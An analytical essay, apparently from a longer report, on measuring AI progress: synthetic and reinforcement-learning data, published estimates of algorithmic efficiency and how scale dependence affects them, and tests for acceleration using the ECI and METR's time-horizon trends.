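Generating training data takes compute, including in reinforcement learning. If a developer keeps one generated token in ten, each token kept takes 26N operations to generate and train on, for a model with N parameters. That is more than four times as many as a token of existing text takes. Synthetic data can therefore relieve a shortage of text, but only by using compute that could have gone into a larger model or more training.

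#### Reinforcement-learning tasks

In reinforcement learning, developers can run short of good tasks even when they have plenty of tokens. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 programming tasks and uses 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 10 billion tokens. Making 1,000 attempts per task would produce 100 billion tokens, but the model would still have only 10,000 tasks to learn from. The number and difficulty of the tasks, and how reliably a program can check the answers, would be better measures of this kind of data than the number of tokens.

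Developers already depend on such data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large system for generating examples of AI agents at work, followed by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. The model's reported 15.5 trillion tokens cover only pretraining. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can collect more simulated data just by adding compute, wherever good simulators exist. Such data could keep growing after pretraining datasets stop growing, and pretraining token counts would not include it.

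### More data or better data

Suppose each token has an average usefulness q compared with a token in some reference dataset. A simple model of training then depends on

effective data = q × D.

Doubling the number of tokens (D) has the same effect as doubling their usefulness (q), so we can't tell from a better model which of the two its developer improved. Published token counts give D but not q.

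Dataset size and filter quality can also change together. If a developer has 100 trillion tokens of raw web text and a crude filter, it might keep only 10 trillion. A better filter could recover another 30 trillion usable tokens, making the dataset four times as large with the same raw text. Or the developer could use the better filter to choose 10 trillion higher-quality tokens, and the published token count wouldn't change.

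The forecasts have the same ambiguity. Villalobos and colleagues counted better filtering as a larger stock of text, but it could also be counted as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who combined their figure with an estimate of algorithmic progress could count the same improvement twice. Synthetic data makes the problem worse because a token count also leaves out the share of pretraining data that is synthetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that scaling laws now include a term for that share.

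Two studies cited by Villalobos and colleagues give some direct evidence on the gains from choosing data more carefully. In one, removing poor text helped less than tripling the dataset, and in the other, better selection helped about as much as 20% more data. Company announcements are less informative. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that Kimi K3 is about 2.5x more efficient than its predecessor, but that figure combines changes to the architecture, training methods and data.

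Researchers could separate data quality from quantity by training identical models on equal numbers of tokens from an old dataset and a new one. Without such comparisons, researchers who test for a break in token counts can mistake better data for slower growth. Kimi K2 used about as many training tokens as Llama 3 did 15 months earlier. If Kimi K2's tokens were twice as useful, effective data grew about 1.8x a year between the two models, even though the published token count barely changed.

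## Whether algorithmic efficiency improves at a steady rate

Researchers rarely train an old design and a new one under the same conditions, so most estimates of algorithmic efficiency come from fitting an equation to the published results of many models.

### A constant rate inside a scaling law

Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla study's scaling law, in which the loss L falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). They let both parts of the loss shrink with time as well:

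L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−α′t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−β′t).

Here t is the date in years. The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast these errors fall as the model and dataset grow, while α′ and β′ set how fast they fall each year at a fixed size.

A year of progress reduces the first term by as much as multiplying N by e^(α′/α) would, and the second by as much as multiplying D by e^(β′/β). Because C ≈ 6ND, the two rates add. Effective compute therefore grows at a continuous rate of

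g = α′/α + β′/β,

and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every (ln 2)/g years. All four parameters are constants, so g is too.

Ho and colleagues collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on three standard text datasets, and kept at most three models from any one paper. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means algorithmic efficiency grew 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

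The interval is much wider if it also covers uncertainty about the equation. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best variants together gave a median of 7.8 months and an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to gains of 1.6x to about 250x a year. Some variants let α and β change over time, so that better algorithms made the loss fall faster as models grew. These predicted the omitted models almost as well as the chosen equation. A constant yearly gain therefore fits the data, but some quite different descriptions of progress fit nearly as well.

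Extrapolating the trend gives a total saving of about 22,000x from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a saving of even 10,000x between any two models in their data.

### Testing for a change in the rate

To check whether the rate had changed, Ho and colleagues added a dummy variable, set to 0 for models published before a chosen date and 1 for later ones, which gave each period its own halving time. They tried the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every date, by a pronounced margin for 2017 but usually only slightly for the others. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but cautioned that the test was under-powered and could have missed weaker changes.

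The result for 2017 is hard to interpret because testing five dates raises the chance of a false alarm, and there were few earlier models for comparison. The Transformer also appeared that year. In a separate fit, Ho and colleagues estimated that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A single jump of that size can look like a faster rate if the test doesn't allow for a jump in level. Ho and colleagues also fitted only non-Transformer models, but the estimate was too noisy to show any significant progress.

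By a rough calculation, the test could reliably have detected only very large changes in the rate of progress. If the models were spread evenly over time, the interval for the overall rate would imply a standard error of about 0.56 orders of magnitude a year for a change in that rate halfway through the period. The test would have only about a 12% chance of detecting a halt in progress. To have an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up, progress would have to accelerate from 2.7x to about 100x a year.

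### Later estimates

More recent studies measure performance with benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed text, so their results also include gains from better data and some from post-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to give each model a capability score, S, and assumed that

S = k·ln C + b,

where k is the capability gained from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the sizes within a generation share the same training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

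Small differences in k have a large effect on the estimated rate because k is the denominator of an exponent. For Llama 2, k was 0.20 and the rate was 4x a year, while for Llama 3.1, k was 0.12 and the rate was 20x. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x.

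The highest estimates measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Once one model has reached a capability, later developers can often match it with far less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute that any developer had used to reach each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks. From 2023 to 2025, this minimum fell by a median of 16x a year across the scores. A weighted average on a log scale gave 57x, rounded to 60x in the title.

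The rates for individual levels ranged from 2.1x a year to about 30,000x. The author gave no weight to the 2.1x figure, which came from two models released five weeks apart, but did count the 30,000x figure, which came from six models released within seven months. Without the 30,000x figure, the weighted average falls from 57x to about 25x, so the median of 16x is the safer summary. In the comments on the MIRI post, a critic suggested that the rates were high because of Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute for their performance. The author removed both models, and the median stayed the same.

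Other objections are harder to answer. Newer developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use, which estimates of training compute leave out. Catch-up also includes distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, but training it required the larger model. A fast catch-up rate is much more useful for predicting how soon other developers will match a frontier model than for predicting how fast the frontier will advance.

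Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running models instead of the compute used to train them. They looked only at open models, to exclude changes in profit margins, and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that efficiency improved about 3x a year. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes most of this gain to distillation, in which small models learn from the largest ones and so improve as those do. The 3x figure therefore matches the original estimate for training mostly by coincidence.

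In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho surveyed estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess, which includes post-training, is 10x a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability score | 6x | 1x to 50x |
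| MIRI | Least compute yet used to match a score, 2023–2025 | 16x or 57x | 2.1x to 30,000x across levels |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Price of running open models, net of hardware | 3x | none given |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training compute, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The estimates for recent years are mostly higher than the one for 2012–2023, but this is weak evidence that progress sped up. The newer estimates include gains that the older one left out, and the ranges overlap heavily. To show an acceleration, researchers would have to apply one method to both periods.

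### How much the known algorithms explain

If algorithms became thousands of times more efficient in a decade, researchers should be able to name the improvements and measure them. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do this with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model at a time with an older version. They measured how much extra compute a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach the same loss after each replacement.

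Most components made little difference. The compute needed fell by a factor of 1.17 with a newer activation function (a simple operation inside each layer), 1.44 with a newer way of encoding word positions, 1.67 with the best optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) compared with an older one, and 1.87 with a change in where the network rescales its internal values. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

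Because the components' effects overlap, restoring four old ones together raised the compute needed by only 1.33x, not the 3.55x obtained by multiplying their separate effects. Moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, with every tested improvement, cut the compute needed by less than 10x at this scale. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs (in which only part of the network works on each token) raised the total reduction to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

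Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss, the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to what remained for each design. The remaining loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the modern Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer with most of its newer components removed had an exponent of −0.089, so those components barely changed how it scaled.

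The different exponents explain why the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Write a for the LSTM's exponent and b for the Transformer's, both without the minus sign. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(b/a). Dividing by C gives a saving proportional to

C^(b/a − 1).

With b = 0.093 and a = 0.067, the Transformer's compute saving grows as about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the saving by about 2.4, even if the Transformer's design stays the same.

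Switching from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's also saves more compute in larger runs, though the saving doesn't grow as a simple power of compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the switch saves almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7x at 10^23. Their calculation assumes that developers followed first one recipe and then the other, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

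Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023, the gains multiply to about 3,360x:

- 352x from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that follow Kaplan's recipe;
- 3.7x from the Chinchilla recipe;
- 2.6x from improvements that save the same share of compute at every scale.

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20.

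Gundlach and colleagues compare their reconstructed total of 3,360x with the original estimate of 22,000x, a gap of 6.5x. However, their total covers 2012 to 2023, while the original estimate starts in 2014. A halving time of 8.4 months would give about 54,000x from 2012, which is 16 times their total. Better data could explain part of the gap, as could smaller improvements that nobody has tested. The original estimate may also be too high.

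### Progress without new algorithms

Suppose a new design saves compute in proportion to C^0.2, and developers then make no further improvements. If training compute grows 5x a year, the measured saving over the old design grows by

5^0.2 = 1.38x a year.

After five years, measured efficiency has increased fivefold. It follows a straight line on a log scale, so it would pass a test for a constant rate. The line is straight only because compute grew at a constant rate. If compute growth slowed to 2.5x a year, measured efficiency growth would fall to 1.2x a year, and if training runs stopped getting larger, measured efficiency would stop growing.

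By the same arithmetic, the measured rate depends on the reference design. Suppose developers keep scaling up one modern Transformer, with compute growing 5x a year. Its measured efficiency grows about 1.9x a year against an LSTM, with an exponent of 0.39, 1.38x a year against an older design with an exponent of 0.2, and not at all against the same Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that fast progress relative to a fixed old algorithm, even if it were certain to continue, would not guarantee any improvement on today's algorithms.

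Some algorithmic improvements help less as training runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out poor training data helped small runs but became less useful as compute grew. Researchers who measured a change like this only in small runs would overestimate its value in frontier runs.

### What this does to forecasts of effective compute

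Multiplying compute growth by efficiency growth causes no error while compute keeps growing at its past rate, because the total is the same however much of the efficiency gain comes from scale. It causes an error when compute growth changes, because any efficiency gain that comes from scale changes too.

Suppose compute, C, has grown 5x a year and measured efficiency has grown 3x a year. If the scale-dependent part of the efficiency gain grows as C^θ, new algorithms account for a factor of only 3/5^θ a year. The table shows how much effective compute would grow over the next five years if compute growth slowed or stopped and new algorithms kept arriving at the same pace.

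| Exponent θ | Yearly gain from new algorithms | Five-year total, compute growing 2.5x a year | Five-year total, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x | about 24,000x | 243x |
| 0.2 | 2.2x | about 12,000x | 49x |
| 0.39 | 1.6x | about 6,100x | 11x |
| 0.68 | none | about 2,200x | 1x |

All four rows fit the past data equally well. A forecaster who assumes the first row when the last is true would overestimate effective compute by a factor of about 11 after a slowdown, and by a factor of 243 if compute stopped growing.

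Mixing reference algorithms causes a different error, even if compute growth never changes. Suppose a forecaster measures efficiency against an LSTM but predicts performance from the scaling exponent of a modern Transformer. With compute growing 5x a year and no new algorithms, the reducible part of the Transformer's loss falls about 14% a year. The forecaster would predict a fall of 19%, because they would count the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM twice, once in the efficiency measurement and again in the steeper exponent.

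Byrnes suspects another kind of double counting in a widely cited guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms improve about 4x a year. If a company's chip utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, and its engineers then restore it to 60%, they might call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain. But an estimate of the company's compute based on its larger stock of chips and normal utilisation already includes that gain.

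Scale dependence matters most for forecasts in which AI systems improve algorithms while compute stays fixed. Forethought used an earlier version of the reconstruction, in which the total efficiency gain was 21,400x. Holding compute at 10^18 FLOP reduced the gain to 155x and lengthened the halving time from about 7 months to about 13 months. Almost all of the remaining gain came from the switch to Transformers.

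Forethought adds that future progress could be slower or faster as a result. Past gains at fixed compute were smaller than they seemed, which suggests slower progress without more compute. But if larger runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, researchers who start with much more compute might find many improvements that were useless to their predecessors. The past rate would then be a poor predictor of progress, even at fixed compute.

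### How far to trust the reconstruction

The 3,360x total depends on extrapolating from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to runs more than 100,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total would change if the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller. It ranged from 485x to about 36,000x with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17x to more than two million without that constraint. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case, so their large share is less uncertain than the total.

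The exponents could be wrong for larger models. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but have published little on scaling LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, LSTMs might do better, which would shrink the gap between the two. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this but say extensive tuning at much larger scales would be too expensive.

The reconstruction may err in the other direction by counting mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2x compute saving. Forethought cites one study estimating a 7x saving at 10^22 FLOP and another estimating 20x at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving grows with compute. If either is right, scale explains even more of past progress.

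The experiments also leave out post-training and everything developed after 2023. This is a serious gap for current forecasts, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 10. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes. However, it finds no conclusive evidence for this.

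The switch from LSTMs to Transformers also can't explain the high estimates for recent years, because the leading language models of those years are all Transformers. Anson Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest. He points out that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 survey without much growth in training compute, so scale-dependent algorithms could not have caused the improvement.

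#### Byrnes and his critics

Byrnes is even more sceptical. He thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency perhaps 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method used to estimate it. He accepts that better data, reinforcement learning and techniques for handling long inputs have mattered a great deal, but doesn't count them in the 10x.

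He checks this against nanochat, a 2026 project that matched the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for about $73. GPT-2 originally cost roughly $43,000 to train. He divides the 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from more efficient software and 8x from better data. The result is compatible with his view, but it isn't an independent test, because he chose the last three factors so that all four would multiply to 600.

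One commenter replied that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six of more than 40 innovations, and listed many used by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A co-author answered that most of these fell outside the period the study covers. This is a fair defence of the study, but it also makes the results less applicable to the present. Byrnes raised his own estimate after the exchange.

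#### A race to train one small model

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) measures progress at a nearly fixed scale using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024. Entrants compete to train a model with about 124 million active parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible. They use the same data and hardware and document every record. Gundlach estimates that algorithmic efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2x a year when better use of data is included.

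These rates support the idea that progress at a fixed small scale is slower than the headline estimates. But they are calculated by spreading a total gain of about 30x over seven years, which assumes that the contest's 2024 starting point represents the methods of 2019. If the contest's entrants had discovered all the improvements themselves over two years, the rate would be about 5.5x a year. Some tricks also work only at one scale, and the contest's founder doesn't expect all of them to carry over to larger models.

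Gundlach's earlier experiments predict a 2.85x gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2019 to 2023, but the speedrun rate implies 6.77x. He thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations.

Progress in the contest has been uneven. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a participant reported testing for a break in the trend without choosing its location in advance. The test placed the break at the twelfth record, with smaller gains per record afterwards. It used the order of the records instead of their dates, so it doesn't show whether yearly progress slowed. Gundlach observes that progress has recently sped up.

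### When compute and time rise together

Even a perfect list of algorithms would not show how much progress came with time and how much with scale, because the two rise together in historical data. If compute C grows at a constant continuous rate r, then C^θ grows at the constant rate θr, so a gain from scale looks the same as a gain from the passage of time. Only models that used an unusually large or small amount of compute for their date can help separate the two effects.

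The original data include such models and span more than eight orders of magnitude. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that this should protect the estimate, because the fit would show no progress if later models with the same compute were no better. That is right when a single design is scaled up, but the data mix 103 Transformers with 127 other models, mostly older, and the chosen equation has no term that lets the benefit of a newer design vary with compute. Any benefit that does vary with compute must be absorbed by the date, the model size or the error term.

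Another problem, which Parker Whitfill raised, is that the equation assumes every developer has equally good algorithms on a given date. Anson Ho concedes this is "clearly false". If developers with better algorithms also train larger models, the fit overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. The bias reverses if researchers publish small models mainly when those models are unusually efficient. Small models then look almost as good as large ones, so the fit underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates the efficiency gain required to produce the same improvement over time.

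Ho says the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated, and calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". If he means the rate on a log scale, 2.7x a year would become about 1.1x. That is an extreme case, not a corrected estimate, but more data of the same kind would not remove the bias.

The Llama comparisons avoid part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute within families that share a recipe. But all three families come from one company, and the method still requires assuming that k is the same for every other developer's models. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they had too little data to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

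### An experiment to separate time from scale

Researchers could remove the correlation between date and compute by choosing both themselves. They would take the best training recipe from each of several dates, such as 2018, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026, and use each one to train models from scratch at the same compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Every recipe would get the same data and tuning effort.

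Comparing training recipes from different years at one compute budget would measure the gain from newer algorithms at that scale. If the logarithm of the gain rose linearly with the recipe's date, progress would have been steady. Comparing the gains across budgets would show whether they depend on scale. If the 2026 recipe saved 10x compute over the 2018 recipe at both 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, the gain would not depend on scale. If it saved 10x at the smaller budget and 100x at the larger, the gain would grow as C^0.25, where C is the compute budget.

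Repeating the runs with datasets from each date would separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to better data. Adding each period's post-training would capture its effect, which existing experiments leave out. The researchers would need to measure both loss on a fixed text and benchmark scores, since a change can improve one much more than the other.

A large developer could easily supply the compute for this test. Running each recipe once at each of five compute budgets, each ten times the last, would take about 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Even ten times that, to allow for tuning, would be about 0.1% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Recipes from five dates would still be too few to detect a modest change in the rate of improvement, and adding datasets and post-training would multiply the number of runs.

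A much smaller experiment could test the most important extrapolation, that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with compute. If the measured exponents hold, the advantage should grow about sixfold as compute rises from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. If it stopped growing in that range, that would undermine most of the 3,360x reconstruction.

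## What trends in capability reveal about the inputs

A developer can keep a model's training compute secret, but anyone with access to the model can test what it can do. Capability scores therefore offer a check on the input trends. The equation behind the benchmark-based efficiency estimates was S = k ln C + b, with k for the effect of compute and b for the quality of the algorithms. If compute grows at a continuous rate g, the score rises each year by

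dS/dt = kg + db/dt.

If compute and algorithmic efficiency grow at constant rates, and each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the capability score, the score follows a straight line over time. A bend means that compute or algorithmic efficiency began to grow faster or slower, that each doubling of compute began to add more or less capability, or that equal steps on the scale don't represent equal gains in capability.

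This check can reveal only large changes. With an average k of 0.168, compute growth of 5x a year adds about 6 ECI points a year. The index has recently risen 14 points a year, and if compute growth fell to 2.5x, it would rise about 3 points a year more slowly. The 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data lie about 1.2 points from their trend, which implies a standard error of about 2.6 points a year for a change in slope halfway through. A test would miss the slowdown about four times in five. Faster algorithmic progress could also cancel it out, so a straight capability trend doesn't prove that each input grew steadily.

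### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a bend in four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning programming tasks.

It fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

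| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with one break if BIC prefers it |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

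Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to an expanding window of past data and scored it by its errors in predicting the next six months. The first window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. To check whether the results depended on the choice of models, it prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record on release, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used daily values of the record.

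Progress accelerated on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best overall predictions for these three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate.

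The reasoning split also uses information that a forecaster in June 2024 would have lacked. There were no public reasoning models to fit a line to, and nobody outside the companies could have known that these models would need a separate trend. The result is good evidence that progress changed, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change.

Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

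With data to September 2026, Epoch AI put growth in the ECI at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. Over three years, the difference is 24 points, as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When the first reasoning models appeared, their fitted line was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

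In the same data, progress seems to have sped up before the reasoning models came out. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. A single line through both years gives 6 points a year, so it doesn't show the change. The evidence for a slow first year depends heavily on GPT-4's score of 126, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. If the true score was near the bottom of that range, progress didn't stall that year.

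### The break in April 2024

Two earlier analyses also place the change before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year, and that the time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a line with one break to an early version of the index, and the break also fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or about 8 and 16 ECI points a year, since one unit is about 24 points.

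The speed-up of 1.95x was just below the twofold threshold set for detecting an acceleration. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 reduced the speed-up to about 1.7x and moved the break to mid-2024.

To find out how quickly this method would detect an acceleration, the researchers tried it on simulated data. In a typical simulation, they created 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, made capability growth speed up at a chosen date, and tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then used the method to try to detect the change from the benchmark scores alone.

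With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when every model accelerated. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate of progress has just doubled, an alarm should raise that probability only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Ho, Denain and colleagues recommend treating alarms as a reason to investigate further.

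The evidence for a break in 2024 is stronger than a single alarm, because growth has stayed fast for two years and the time horizon trend also changes slope. But the two measures cover many of the same models, so they are not independent evidence.

### METR's doubling times

The growth rate of the time horizon depends strongly on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and published doubling times for both.

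| Models included | Original suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6x a year) | 196 days (3.6x a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6x a year) | 131 days (6.9x a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10x a year) | 89 days (17x a year) |

For models from before 2023, the larger suite's trend reuses the original estimates.

Forecasts depend heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A year of growth at the rate since 2019 would raise that to about 44 hours, roughly a working week, while a year at the rate since 2024 would raise it to about 210 hours, more than a working month.

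Changing the tasks also changes the measured trend. METR estimates that progress since 2023 looks 20% faster with the larger suite, even though most of the models are the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

One of the original paper's main authors warned that readers overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026). The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

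In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a quarter. It also found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

These problems affect the trend much less than they affect the estimates for individual models. Replacing 12 hours with 7 hours 11 minutes removes about three-quarters of a doubling. Spread over the two years since the start of 2024, that would lengthen the doubling time from 89 to about 97 days. ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in how long people take on each task in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a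 possible bias that has not been tested and could still affect the trend.

#### An uneven scale

Another problem is that tasks that take people ten times as long are not always harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

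Frontier models crossed most of this easy range just as growth in the time horizon accelerated. METR estimates a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which is a doubling every 80 days. If the scale had caused all of the acceleration, growth should have fallen back to its earlier rate afterwards. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 the horizon still doubled about every 97 days, twice as fast as the trend since 2019. The uneven scale therefore probably explains some of the acceleration but not most of it.

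Measuring tasks by how long they take humans can't explain the bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which doesn't use human times. But the ECI scale is also partly arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and equal rises in points don't mean equal rises in benchmark accuracy. A straight line on the ECI means only that progress was steady in the units that best explain how models' benchmark scores relate to one another.

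### A predicted plateau

A February 2026 preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, draws the opposite conclusion from METR's data. It fits the data for 15 frontier models released up to November 2025 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The fitted curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, so on this view growth had already begun to slow.

A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August. If the steepest point falls between those two estimates, the ceiling is about three to four and a half hours. Both models have longer horizons on METR's larger suite, which would put the ceiling at about four to seven hours.

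The simple sigmoid's forecast has almost certainly failed. Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling within days of the preprint's date. Its 12-hour horizon is uncertain, and the estimate from private tasks alone is just above seven hours. But METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now has to carry a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

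The sigmoid fitted the past well partly because of how the preprint measured errors. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These errors are in time rather than log time, so the few models with the longest horizons dominate the result. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as one from one hour to two.

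The preprint's main model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base component covers pretraining and ordinary post-training, the reasoning component applies only to reasoning models, and each follows its own sigmoid. According to the fit, base capabilities grew fastest in November 2024, and reasoning capabilities would grow fastest in June 2026. Several such components in succession can look like exponential growth for a long time, but growth stops when no new one appears.

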